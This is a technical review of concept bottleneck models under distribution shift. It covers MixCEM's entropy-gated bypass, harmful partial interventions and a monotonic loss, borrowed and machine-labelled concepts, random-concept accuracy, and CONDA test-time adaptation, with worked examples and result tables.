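$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)\sim P_{\text{test}}}\big[\mathcal{I}(x,S,c_S)_y\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)\sim P_{\text{real}}}\big[P(y \mid c_S)\big].$$

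The left side averages $\mathcal{I}(x,S,c_S)_y$, the probability that the corrected model gives to the true label, over the test data. The right side is the average probability that the ideal classifier gives to the true label.

Suppose a simplified version of CUB has 200 equally common species, each with one fixed set of concept values. If the supplied values divide the species into $m$ groups, the bound is $m/200$. Knowing only whether the crown is blue gives two groups and a bound of 1%. If ten corrections gave 150 groups, the bound would be 75%. A model that scores below the bound would be more accurate if it ignored the photograph and predicted the species from the supplied values alone.

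The formal definition is too strict because it requires the condition to hold for every possible test distribution. If the test set contained only species without blue crowns, even the ideal classifier would miss the 1% bound after learning the crown's colour, since it would be choosing among 190 species. The standard makes more sense for shifts that change the images but not the mix of species, as most of the paper's tests do.

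The researchers estimate the bound with a small network that predicts the label from the true concept values. During training, they hide each value with a probability of 25% so that the network learns to handle missing values. With 112 concepts, however, almost no training example would have most of its values hidden, as happens when someone has corrected only a few concepts. The estimated bound is therefore probably too low in those cases, and a model can exceed it without reaching the true bound. The problem is smaller when there are few concepts or when nearly all of them have been corrected.

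### How MixCEM limits the bypass

MixCEM builds on the observations that corrections in a plain CBM work on shifted images because they set concepts to constant values, and that concept predictions tend to be less certain on noisy images. It therefore gives each concept a constant part and an input-dependent part, and shrinks the input-dependent part when the concept prediction is uncertain.

For concept $i$, MixCEM learns one fixed vector for "present", $\bar{c}_i^{+}$, and another for "absent", $\bar{c}_i^{-}$. It computes two further vectors, $r_i^{+}(x)$ and $r_i^{-}(x)$, from the photograph and combines them as

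$$c_i^{\pm} = \bar{c}_i^{\pm} + \big(1 - H(\hat{p}_i)\big)\, r_i^{\pm}(x), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The entropy $H$ is 0 when the model gives the concept a probability of 0% or 100%, and 1 when it gives 50%. The model then mixes the two vectors as a CEM does. A correction sets $\hat{p}_i$ to 1 or 0 in this mixture, but the factor $1-H$ still uses the model's own prediction.

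At $\hat{p}=0.95$, the entropy is 0.29, so the model keeps about 71% of the input-dependent part. At $\hat{p}=0.6$, the entropy is 0.97 and it keeps about 3%. In the jay example, where noise had changed the input-dependent amount to −3, a prediction of 0.6 for "crest" would bring that amount to −0.09. After a correction, the total would be 0.91 and the model would output "jay". With a prediction of 0.95, the total would be −1.14 and the model would still output "bunting" even after the correction.

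Entropy is symmetric, so a prediction of 0.05 also keeps 71%. If noise makes the model almost sure that a jay has no crest, a person can correct the crest, but most of the misleading information stays. The design works only when the model is uncertain on shifted images, but a concept predictor that relies on a familiar shortcut may be confidently wrong.

To reduce overconfidence, the researchers rescale the concept predictions after training. They replace each concept's probability with $\sigma(a_i z_i + b_i)$, where $z_i$ is the concept's logit and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are fitted on validation data. With $a_i = 0.5$ and $b_i = 0$, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.81, and the model keeps only about 31% of the input-dependent part. This usually helped on noisy images, most clearly on the datasets with few concepts. But the validation data come from the same source as the training data, so the rescaled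 confidence could still be too high after a shift.

The training loss has three terms:

$$L_Y\big(f(\hat{c}),\,y\big) + \lambda_c \sum_i L_{C_i}\big(\hat{p}_i,\,c_i\big) + \lambda_p L_Y\big(f(\bar{c}),\,y\big).$$

The first two are the usual label and concept losses. The third, the prior error, is the label loss when the label predictor receives only fixed vectors, chosen according to the true concept values. It trains the model for cases where an image is badly shifted, a person has corrected every concept, and no input-dependent parts remain. Without it, the label predictor could learn to rely on the bypass for information that the concepts already provide.

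Training also corrects random concepts (RandInt) and randomly drops some input-dependent vectors. At test time, the model averages 50 predictions, each with different vectors dropped.

The prior error seems to be a major reason the model responds well to corrections. With a small $\lambda_p$, corrections helped less on both clean and noisy images. With a normal $\lambda_p$, they still worked well without any concept loss, and removing RandInt mattered less than it does for a CEM. The ablations don't include a version without the entropy factor, so it's unclear how much that factor contributes by itself.

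### Results on shifted images

MixCEM's largest advantage over CEM was about 48 percentage points, on noisy AwA2 images with nine concepts. On those images, its largest advantage over IntCEM, which trains on simulated corrections, was about 41 points. On images reduced to a quarter of their size, MixCEM led both by up to about 20 points when all concepts had their true values. The researchers found similar improvements with blur and with random rotation and rescaling.

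MixCEM's gains are smaller without corrections. With 5% noise on the 22-concept version of CUB, MixCEM reached 29.7% accuracy and CEM 24.1%. Both identify over 74% of the birds in clean photographs, so MixCEM prevents only a small part of the drop in accuracy. Above 10% noise, its advantage without corrections disappeared, although corrections still helped it more.

MixCEM usually met the estimated bound on noisy images, and it was the only model with a bypass that did. It fell below the bound on CIFAR-10 and briefly on CelebA, which the researchers attribute to unreliable concept labels. On AwA2 with nine concepts and on CelebA, it exceeded the bound once every concept was corrected. Since the bound is the best possible accuracy from the concept values alone, MixCEM must also have used information from the noisy images.

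In another test, the models were trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographs of house numbers. They had to judge whether 11 digits add up to more than a quarter of the maximum possible sum, with only five of the digits labelled as concepts. With all five concepts corrected, MixCEM's AUC was about 31 points higher than CEM's, but the researchers had struggled to make CEMs learn this task at all. MixCEM's lead of about three points over ProbCBM is a fairer indication of its advantage. ProbCBM represents each concept by a distribution over vectors, and correcting a concept also enters a constant, because it replaces the sampled vector with a fixed average.

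Results were mixed on TravelingBirds, where each species' type of background changes between training and testing. With 22 concepts, MixCEM was the most accurate model on the new backgrounds, and it beat IntCEM by more than ten points when all concepts were corrected. With the full set of 112 concepts, it still beat IntCEM, but ProbCBM, the plain CBM and the hybrid CBM were all more accurate than MixCEM when no concepts were corrected.

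The researchers suggest that ProbCBM does well because its fixed vectors force the model to represent birds in the same way whatever the background. That may be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain the hybrid CBM's results, since that model's unlabelled units can carry information about the background. The entropy factor may also be less useful here than with noise. A pasted bird is still clear, so the concept predictor is probably less uncertain, and MixCEM may leave its bypass open.

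According to the paper, MixCEM doesn't always recover its full accuracy on shifted images when concepts are missing. It also needs more parameters and more tuning than a CEM.

### When correcting some concepts makes predictions worse

People will rarely check all 112 concepts. A birdwatcher might correct two and stop, so each correction should make the model more accurate, or at least no less accurate. Leakage can prevent this even on familiar images. In the 2025 experiments on the incomplete datasets, joint CBMs that pass logits to the label predictor lost accuracy as the researchers corrected more concepts.

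Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, measure this effect. Let $R_S$ be the average label loss after someone corrects the concepts in $S$, and $R_\varnothing$ the loss before any correction. The harm from those corrections is

$$\eta(S) = R_S - R_\varnothing,$$

which is positive when the corrections make predictions worse. The researchers distinguish partial harm, after some concepts are corrected, from endpoint harm, after all of them are.

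They study hybrid CBMs, with concept scores $\hat{c}$ and unlabelled units $z$. Espinosa Zarlenga, who defended leakage in an earlier 2026 paper and is a co-author of this one, had proposed two conditions under which such leakage should be benign. For a hybrid CBM they are

$$I(y; z \mid c) \approx I(y; x \mid c), \qquad I(y; c_i \mid c_{-i}) \approx I(y; \hat{c}_i \mid z, \hat{c}_{-i}),$$

where $c_{-i}$ means all the concepts except $i$. Under the first condition, sufficiency, the unlabelled units contain everything the photograph reveals about the label beyond the concepts. Under the second, localisation, each concept's score adds as much information about the label as the concept itself does, so that information isn't duplicated in $z$.

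Verghese and colleagues prove that these conditions don't guarantee safe corrections. In a version of their counterexample, the label is the sum of 1 if the bird has a blue crown and 10 if it has a long tail. Only "blue crown" is a listed concept. The unlabelled unit records whether the *predicted* crown value differs from the tail value, and the label predictor recovers the tail value by comparing the unit with the crown score.

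A bird with both properties has the label 11. If the concept predictor misses the crown, its crown score is 0. The tail value is 1, so the unit records a difference. The label predictor correctly infers a long tail and answers 10, which is 1 too low. If someone then corrects the crown score to 1, the unit still records a difference, so the label predictor infers a short tail and answers 1. The accurate correction has increased the error from 1 to 10.

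If the predictor gets the crown wrong on 1% of birds, the average squared error rises from 0.01 to 1. Localisation holds exactly, and sufficiency falls short by only 0.08 bits out of 1. In general, the harm can be arbitrarily large while both conditions hold almost perfectly. But its size depends on the units of the label. With $b$ in place of 10 and an error rate of $p$, the harm is $(b^2-1)p$, so it can be huge only if $b$ is. For a fixed $b$, it shrinks as the concept predictor improves.

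The counterexample also needs a label predictor that can compare two values in a way that a linear one can't. The label predictors in the paper's experiments are linear, so any harm there must arise differently. For example, if a "blue crown" score averages 0.6 on birds with blue crowns, the label predictor may learn weights that suit 0.6. Setting the score to 1 would then give the crown too much influence until someone corrects other concepts as well.

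### A loss for the steps in between

The endpoint loss from Espinosa Zarlenga's earlier paper penalises wrong labels only when every concept has its true value, so it doesn't constrain predictions made after only some concepts have been corrected. Suppose a photograph's label loss goes from 0.9 to 0.7 to 1.0 to 0.3 as someone corrects three concepts. The final loss is low, but stopping after two corrections leaves a higher loss than making none.

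Verghese and colleagues add a second term, the monotonic loss:

$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\; \ell_{S\cup\{i\}} - \ell_S\big)\big].$$

Here $\ell_S$ is one photograph's label loss after the corrections in $S$, and $i$ is the next concept to correct. In the example, the three steps have penalties of 0, 0.3 and 0. There are too many possible sequences to try them all, so training samples five steps at random for each batch. The term adjusts the unlabelled units and the label predictor but is blocked from changing the concept scores, because otherwise the model could avoid the penalty by predicting concepts less accurately.

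A model that ignored corrections would also have a monotonic loss of zero, which is one reason to combine that loss with the endpoint loss. In experiments on artificial data with five listed concepts, the researchers checked all 32 sets of corrections and all 120 orders of making them. With neither loss, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. The endpoint loss removed the average harm at the end but not along the way. Adding the monotonic loss cut the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%, and with moderate weights, task accuracy changed by less than 0.05 points.

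They then trained models on 80 different sets of 50 CUB concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Without either loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the label loss by an average of 0.0198. With the endpoint loss alone, it lowered the label loss by an average of 0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders still passed through a harmful state. Adding the second loss reduced that share to 51.4% and the average largest harm along the way from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Task accuracy was about 78% for all three kinds of model, and concept errors were slightly higher with the new losses.

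These percentages make the problem sound bigger than it was, because an order counted as harmful if the average loss rose by more than a hundred-millionth at any intermediate point. A rise of 0.0054 lowers the typical probability of the right species by about half a percent of its value, from 40% to 39.8%, for example. Some photographs may have been affected more than the average, but the paper doesn't report how often a correction changed a right answer to a wrong one.

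Some of the harm may also come from the corrections themselves. The corrected values came from CUB's noisy labels for individual photographs, so a correction sometimes replaced a right prediction with a wrong one.

Corrections did more harm when the listed concepts carried less information about the species. The association was statistically clear, though fairly weak on CUB. This is plausible because a model with a less complete list gains more by relying on its unlabelled units. Those units stay fixed during a correction, so the label predictor can receive a combination of concept scores and other information that did not occur in training. This can happen even with a complete list, if someone corrects the value for a jay's crown but leaves a wrong value for its wing.

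Leakage is harmless in this sense if correcting another concept never increases the average loss, whatever the order of corrections. This test is stricter than checking the result only after every concept has been corrected, but Verghese and colleagues applied it only to data from the same source as the training data. On shifted images, the unlabelled units may carry misleading information, and each correction may also create an unfamiliar combination of values. Training a model to avoid harmful corrections on clean photographs may not prevent them on noisy ones.

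### What simulated experts leave out

Nearly all these experiments replace the human expert with the dataset's own labels. The simulated expert always follows those labels, never gets tired and usually picks concepts at random. Because CUB labels concepts by species, the corrections can also include properties that the photograph doesn't show, such as the crown colour of a bird hidden by noise. Most of the 112 values together nearly identify the species. The CBM's recovery from 14.4% to 98.0% on noisy photographs therefore doesn't show that a birdwatcher looking at the same photographs could achieve anything similar.

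Shifts can make people and models fail on the same concepts. If blur hides a bird's crown, the model's score for the crown becomes unreliable, and a person can't see the crown to correct it. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* lists this as a possible failure of MixCEM, since the misleading information may remain if nobody can intervene.

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou tried to make the expert more realistic by using CUB annotators' ratings of how visible each property was, from 1 for "not visible" to 4 for "definitely visible", as the expert's confidence. They chose which concepts to correct using this confidence, the model's uncertainty and the concept's importance for the label. On a joint CBM, considering the expert's confidence made corrections more useful. They also simulated an expert who sometimes gives wrong values, and argue that confidence matters especially when backgrounds have shifted. The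 ratings describe the original photographs, so they would still roughly apply to a bird on a new background but would be too high for a badly blurred one.

Assuming that experts are perfect also favours models that defer completely to corrections. If an expert gets each of CUB's 28 concept groups wrong 10% of the time, independently, there is about a 95% chance that a full set of corrections contains a mistake. A plain CBM would have no other information to offset the mistake, whereas a model with a bypass might still classify the bird correctly. Measuring that trade-off would require people to correct concepts using only the shifted photograph.

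## Concepts learned from other datasets or labelled by other models

Many concept models face distribution shift before deployment. Few image datasets include concept labels, so developers often train the model to recognize a concept such as "striped" on a different dataset, whose images differ from the ones the model will classify. Alternatively, they use another model to label their own images, and some of those labels are wrong.

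### Where borrowed concepts come from

To find a concept's direction in a frozen network's activations, Yuksekgonul and colleagues use about 50 pairs of images, with one image in each pair showing the concept and the other lacking it. They train a linear classifier to separate the two groups and take the vector $v_j$ at right angles to its boundary. An image with activations $a$ then gets the score

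$$s_j = \frac{\langle a, v_j\rangle}{\lVert v_j\rVert^2}.$$

The 170 concepts for everyday photographs came from Broden, a collection labelled for objects, textures and settings. The eight for skin lesions came from a separate dermatology dataset. When a concept such as "stripes" has no example images, its direction is the vector for that word from CLIP, a vision-language model trained to match images and text.

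The table gives accuracy for the photographs and AUC for the lesions, in percent.

| Task | Original network | Borrowed concepts | With side connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8 | 77.7 | 87.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1 | 52.0 | 68.0 |
| Skin lesions, first collection | 96.3 | 94.7 | 96.2 |
| Skin lesions, second collection | 82.1 | 73.6 | 80.1 |

The eight-concept model scores 8.5 points below the original network on the second lesion collection, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that it matches the network on both. Their claim is fair for the first. On CIFAR-100, replacing the Broden concepts with 527 text descriptions raised accuracy from 52.0% to 60.0%. The researchers warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialist concepts such as the "blue-whitish veil" of some melanomas.

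Other designs use a model to label the task's own photographs. The label-free CBM uses CLIP to measure how similar each photograph is to the concept's name. VLG-CBM uses Grounding DINO, an object detector that looks for whatever a text describes, and marks a concept as present when the detector is confident enough. Both then train a concept layer to reproduce these labels.

### High accuracy from meaningless concepts

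In symbols, a concept layer $\pi$ is faithful by the definition of Schmalwasser and colleagues if it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim P_{\text{task}}}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi(f(x)),\, c)\big],$$

where $f(x)$ is the frozen network's activations, $c$ the true concept values and $P_{\text{task}}$ the distribution of the task's own data. Borrowed images change the distribution of $x$, and machine-made labels replace $c$. The label $y$ doesn't appear in the definition, so random projections can violate it and still classify well.

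For example, suppose a network has only two activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and a photograph gives them the values 3 and 1. Define two arbitrary "concepts" as $a_1 + 2a_2$ and $2a_1 - a_2$. Both scores are 5, and only the activations 3 and 1 produce them. A label predictor can therefore recover the activations from the scores and apply the original classifier.

Schmalwasser and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the activations vary in only $m$ independent directions and the original classifier is linear, then $m$ random concepts are almost surely enough to recover its predictions exactly. This remains true if the scores are passed through an invertible squashing function. Real activations seem to lie near curved surfaces rather than flat ones, but these surfaces often have far fewer dimensions than the network has activations. The number of random concepts needed to preserve distances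 on such a surface grows in proportion to its dimension, but only logarithmically with the number of activations.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CUB and Elements, a set of artificial images, support this. As they added random concepts, accuracy approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck. Post-hoc models did only marginally better with real concepts than with the same number of random ones. So we can't infer much about the 170 Broden concepts from their 52.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100 without comparing it with the accuracy of 170 random directions.

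Tapli and colleagues found the same weakness by changing the names. They gave a linear concept model random strings such as "yeoxs" as its concepts, and in another run terms from Wikipedia's page on Roman law. It still classified more than 85% of the images in ImageNet100, a set of everyday photographs in 100 classes. If $W_c$ holds the weights of the concept layer and $W_f$ those of the label predictor, the output is

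$$W_f W_c f(x) = W f(x),$$

which is an ordinary linear classifier on the activations. The collapse is complete only if the concept list is long enough, because the product can't use more independent directions than there are concepts. Tapli and colleagues had 4,751 relevant concepts and 2,500 random strings for a network with 2,048 activations, so neither list was much of a restriction. Eight lesion concepts are a real one.

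Their remedy is a concept layer with a non-linear step in the middle. With this layer, random strings lower accuracy on ImageNet100 by roughly 25 points, so the choice of concepts starts to matter. Accuracy with relevant concepts also fell, from 88.0% to 82.3%, though their distillation loss brought it back to about 85.5%. Random strings still give accuracy well above 50%, where guessing among the 100 classes would give 1%, so meaningless concepts remain useful to the model.

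### Borrowed images and the size of the shift

How wrong can a concept layer become when it moves to new images? Schmalwasser and colleagues apply a result from the theory of domain adaptation:

$$J_{\text{task}} \;\le\; J_{\text{aux}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat d + \Omega + \lambda.$$

Here $J_{\text{task}}$ and $J_{\text{aux}}$ are the average concept errors on the task's images and the borrowed images. The divergence $\hat d$ measures how easily a simple classifier can tell the two sets of images apart. $\Omega$ accounts for the limited number of samples, and $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that a single concept layer can achieve on both sets.

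They estimate the divergence by training a classifier to predict from the activations which collection an image came from. If its error rate is $\epsilon$, then $\hat d \approx 2(1-2\epsilon)$. A classifier that can only guess has $\epsilon = 0.5$ and gives a divergence of zero. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the divergence is 1.8 and adds 0.9 to the bound. No error can exceed 1, so the bound guarantees almost nothing for collections that look clearly different. It is more useful for comparing candidate collections.

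The bound also requires $\lambda$ to be small. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat it as negligible under covariate shift, but this is a strong assumption because a linear layer must also be able to express the meaning that the two collections share. If the network encodes striped wallpaper and striped wings along different directions, there may be no single direction that works well for both.

Across pairs of four Elements collections, the divergence and the loss of concept accuracy on the new images had a correlation above 0.9. In the same test on CUB and Broden, after concepts such as "bill" and "beak" were matched, the correlation was above 0.85. With only two collections, that result may reflect little more than the difference between testing on the same collection and testing on the other one.

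### Why consistent labelling mistakes do more harm

Machine-made labels avoid the change of images. Let $\tilde c(x)$ be the machine's label and $c^*(x)$ the true one. For standard losses and a linear concept layer, Schmalwasser and colleagues show that training on $\tilde c$ gives the same layer as training on the truth if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c(x) - c^*(x)) \otimes f(x)\big] = 0.$$

The symbol $\otimes$ multiplies every labelling error by every activation. The condition holds if the labels are perfect, or if the mistakes average out so that no activation is systematically higher or lower when the labeller errs.

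Kim and colleagues had LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, label photographs of can openers and letter openers. LLaVA often labelled an opener as wooden because the table under it was wooden. Suppose 20 of 100 openers are wooden and 80 are metal, and half of each kind lie on wooden tables. A labeller that answers "wooden" for any wood in the picture will mislabel the 40 metal openers on wooden tables, and a concept layer that learns these labels perfectly will make the same 40 mistakes.

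Now suppose another labeller flips 40% of the labels at random. Wooden openers get the label "wooden" 60% of the time and metal ones 40% of the time. With enough photographs, a concept layer can still learn to put all the wooden openers above 0.5 and all the metal ones below it. The error rate is the same, but the concept survives. (Strictly, the flips don't satisfy the condition, because they pull the scores for wooden openers down and those for metal ones up. This makes the layer less confident without changing its yes/no answers.)

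### Results where the true concepts are known

Each Elements image in the final task shows one object with a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square. The true concepts are known for every image, so Schmalwasser and colleagues could measure faithfulness directly. They also replaced the trained label predictor with the best fixed rule for mapping true concept values to the 36 classes. Unlike a trained predictor, this rule can't adjust to concept scores that no longer match their concepts.

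| How the concept layer learned | Concept accuracy on the task | Label accuracy, trained predictor | Label accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70 | 100 | 99 |
| Several objects, at least one with it | 89 | 100 | 85 |
| Visually distinct images, such as abstract patterns | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| Task images, 25% of labels flipped at random | 98 | 100 | 98 |
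| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

The trained predictor is almost perfect in every row, so task accuracy reveals none of the failures. Labels from all three models do a lot of damage, while random flips do little. The concept layer trained on visually distinct images is 98% accurate on such images, so testing it on them wouldn't reveal the problem either.

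The direct measures don't fully agree in the second row, where concept accuracy is only 70% but the fixed rule is right 99% of the time. Most likely, the directions are right but the thresholds are wrong. If every colour scores too high, many yes/no answers are wrong, but the true colour can still score highest. The learned directions have an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with those learned from true labels, which fits this explanation.

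Grounding DINO, by contrast, seldom detected these concepts, which Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute to its training on natural images. If the 36 classes combine, say, four shapes, three colours and three textures, each image contains only three of the ten concepts, and always answering "absent" is right 70% of the time. A layer with 85% concept accuracy can therefore still miss many of the concepts the rule needs.

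These experiments also show that a faithful layer can leak. The layer that learned from true labels on the task's images made no concept errors, but one leakage score for its trained label predictor was 0.56, the highest of the four collections. The layer that learned from visually distinct images had a concept error of 0.49 and a lower leakage score, 0.41. Makonnen and colleagues' measure varied little, staying between 0.0040 and 0.0048. The evidence that an unfaithful layer can have no leakage is weaker, because it relies on the fixed rule, for which the leakage score is zero by definition.

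Kim and colleagues found a similar problem with real photographs, using the Waterbirds dataset. They built a post-hoc model from CLIP's text vectors for the 112 bird concepts, none of which concerns the background. A classifier could predict the background from this model's concept scores 72.8% of the time, compared with 53.0% for the model with human labels. Accuracy in the worst group was 31.6% for the CLIP-based model and 85.0% for the model with human labels. They suggest that CLIP may have learned to associate birds with scenery from its training data, or that graded scores leak more information than yes/no values.

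Worst-group accuracy rose to 80.8% with LLaVA's yes/no answers as labels for the same 112 concepts. But LLaVA answers "yes" too often. It found 92% of the properties that were present, but only 21% of its "yes" answers were correct. For a typical bird with 11 of the 112 properties, those averages imply about 40 wrong values, whereas answering "absent" every time would give 11. A model can evidently be robust to a misleading background even when many of its concepts are badly mislabelled.

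### Editing out a misleading concept

An edit to a post-hoc model, unlike an intervention, changes the label predictor for every photograph. If "forest" has a large weight for "blue jay", a person can set that weight to zero. Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran a user study in which people edited models by giving feedback on concepts. They report that these edits significantly improved performance under the shift, without retraining or any data from the new setting.

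This makes editing attractive when nobody can collect new data, but how well it works depends on the quality of the concept directions. Suppose the direction for "forest" is $(1, 0)$ and that for "blue crown" is $(0.6, 0.8)$. Moving a jay from a forest to a car park changes its activations from $(1, 1)$ to $(0, 1)$. The "blue crown" score then falls from 1.4 to 0.8, although the crown is the same. Deleting the weight on "forest" does not remove this effect. A side connection, if the model has one, can also still carry information about the background. The retraining results on Waterbirds, described earlier, show that deleting weights without refitting the others can help some groups but severely reduce accuracy for the rest.

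Kim and colleagues object that someone still has to choose which weights to delete, so they try to remove misleading concepts before training. GPT-3, a language model, proposes concepts for each class, and LLaVA describes every training photograph. The method then finds words in the descriptions that correlate with the label and drops any proposed concept that resembles one of them. For the openers, this removed five of 47 concepts and caught the known shortcut, the can that usually appears beside a can opener.

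Correlation doesn't show whether a word is misleading or useful, though, and the filter also leaves in some unsuitable concepts. For example, "a counter" remained and counted towards "can opener", but it sounds more like a kitchen surface than part of a tool.

To address the wooden-table problem, Kim and colleagues added a step that cuts the main object out of its background before LLaVA answers. The share of can openers it called wooden fell from 21% to 3%, and the share of letter openers from 41% to 11%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 80% to 90% when they relabelled this concept and a second one. The new answers are more plausible, but they had no true labels for "wooden" to check them against, so some correct answers may have been lost too.

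### Adapting the concept layer after deployment

Another option is to adapt the model to the new images. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) proposes CONDA, a method that does this without labels for the new images or access to the original training data. It does require the mean and covariance of the concept scores for each class, saved from training.

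CONDA first uses two classifiers without a bottleneck to predict the label of each new image. One matches the image to class names, and the other is a linear classifier on the activations. CONDA keeps the more confident prediction, $\hat y$, and then adapts the model in three steps.

The first step moves the concept directions. Let $D(v, \ell)$ be the distance between an image's concept scores $v$ and the typical scores for class $\ell$, scaled by how much those scores usually vary. For each image, the step minimises

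$$\log \frac{D(v, \hat y)}{\operatorname{mean}_{\ell \ne \hat y} D(v, \ell)},$$

plus a penalty for moving the directions far from where they started. The second step refits the label predictor to the guessed labels. The third adds new concept directions, with penalties that keep them from duplicating the existing ones.

The table gives label accuracy on the shifted images as a percentage averaged over classes. The "learned" concepts come from optimising for accuracy rather than from a list of names.

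| Shifted data | Class-name matching | Linear classifier | Post-hoc model, before → after | Learned concepts, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 66.7 | 84.1 | 82.6 → 84.4 | 89.8 → 85.1 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 51.9 | 55.3 | 51.5 → 53.9 | 72.3 → 70.8 |
| Waterbirds | 61.1 | 54.1 | 32.0 → 60.7 | 45.0 → 61.1 |
| Cats and dogs in new settings | 94.7 | 80.4 | 84.5 → 93.7 | 90.5 → 93.8 |
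| Tissue scans from new hospitals | 84.6 | 93.7 | 89.7 → 91.2 | 95.0 → 92.5 |

The gain of almost 29 points on Waterbirds is the largest, but adaptation made the learned concepts worse on three of the five datasets. After adaptation, most models end up close to the accuracy of the better of the two classifiers that supplied the guesses, so models that started below that level improve and models that started above it get worse. This pattern suggests that CONDA works largely by copying those classifiers. The learned concepts on CIFAR-100 are the exception, since they lose accuracy but remain far more accurate than both classifiers.

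The first step carries the most risk of changing what the concepts mean. Restoring the old distribution of concept scores makes sense when the shift is only noise or blur, because the scores should look the same as before. But suppose the model has a "water" concept, and the waterbirds in the new photographs stand on land. Their "water" scores should now be low, but the first step pushes them back towards the high values that waterbirds had in training. The concept would then detect waterbirds instead of water, while still being called "water".

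Choi and colleagues also distinguish these two kinds of shift, and their tests of the separate steps fit the distinction. Moving the concept directions helped most on corrupted images and did little on Waterbirds, where most of the gain came from refitting the label predictor. This suggests that leaving the directions alone is safer when the scene has changed. None of the three steps uses concept labels, so higher accuracy from the label predictor after adaptation doesn't show that the "striped" concept still detects stripes.

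### Measuring faithfulness without concept labels

Direct measurement requires true concept values for images from the new setting. The fixed-rule test also requires a known rule that connects the concepts to the label. Elements has both, but few real datasets do, so researchers have proposed substitutes.

The divergence between collections comes closest to replacing the labels. Schmalwasser and colleagues say it needs no concept labels for the new data, but their procedure for CUB and Broden uses images from the new collection that are known to lack each concept. For a rare concept, a random sample might work instead. A classifier may also separate two collections by differences in lighting or image borders that may not affect the concept, so a high divergence is a reason to check the concept but doesn't prove that it has failed.

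Their measure for machine-made labels correlates the labelling errors with the activations. It requires the true labels, so it can diagnose a known failure but can't replace those labels. Its ranking of labellers is also doubtful. On Elements, the average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so Grounding DINO ranks best. Yet the fixed rule reached only 4% with Grounding DINO's concepts, against 54% and 78% with the others.

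Tapli and colleagues' substitute needs no concept labels, but it evaluates the list of concepts rather than the concept layer. They measure how strongly a vision-language model matches each image to each concept, keep the 100 best matches and convert them into shares $p_k$ that add up to 1. The entropy $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches 4.61 when all 100 match equally well. With one vision-language model, SAIL, relevant concepts scored 3.66 on ImageNet100 and Roman-law terms scored 4.50, equivalent to spreading the match evenly over about 39 and 90 concepts, respectively.

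The Roman-law terms scored better than the relevant concepts in four of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, so the full results don't support the paper's claim of a clear separation across models. With CLIP on bird photographs, the Roman-law terms scored 4.42 and the true bird attributes 4.46. Even a reliable version of this test would show only that a list of concepts suits the images. The scores assigned to those concepts could still be unfaithful.

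Labelling a sample of the new images may take less work than the search for substitutes suggests. If a concept layer detects 80% of the blue crowns in a new collection, estimating that share to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 60 photographs of birds with blue crowns. If one bird in ten has a blue crown, finding those 60 means checking about 600 random photographs. The same 600 can be used for every other concept that is at least as common.
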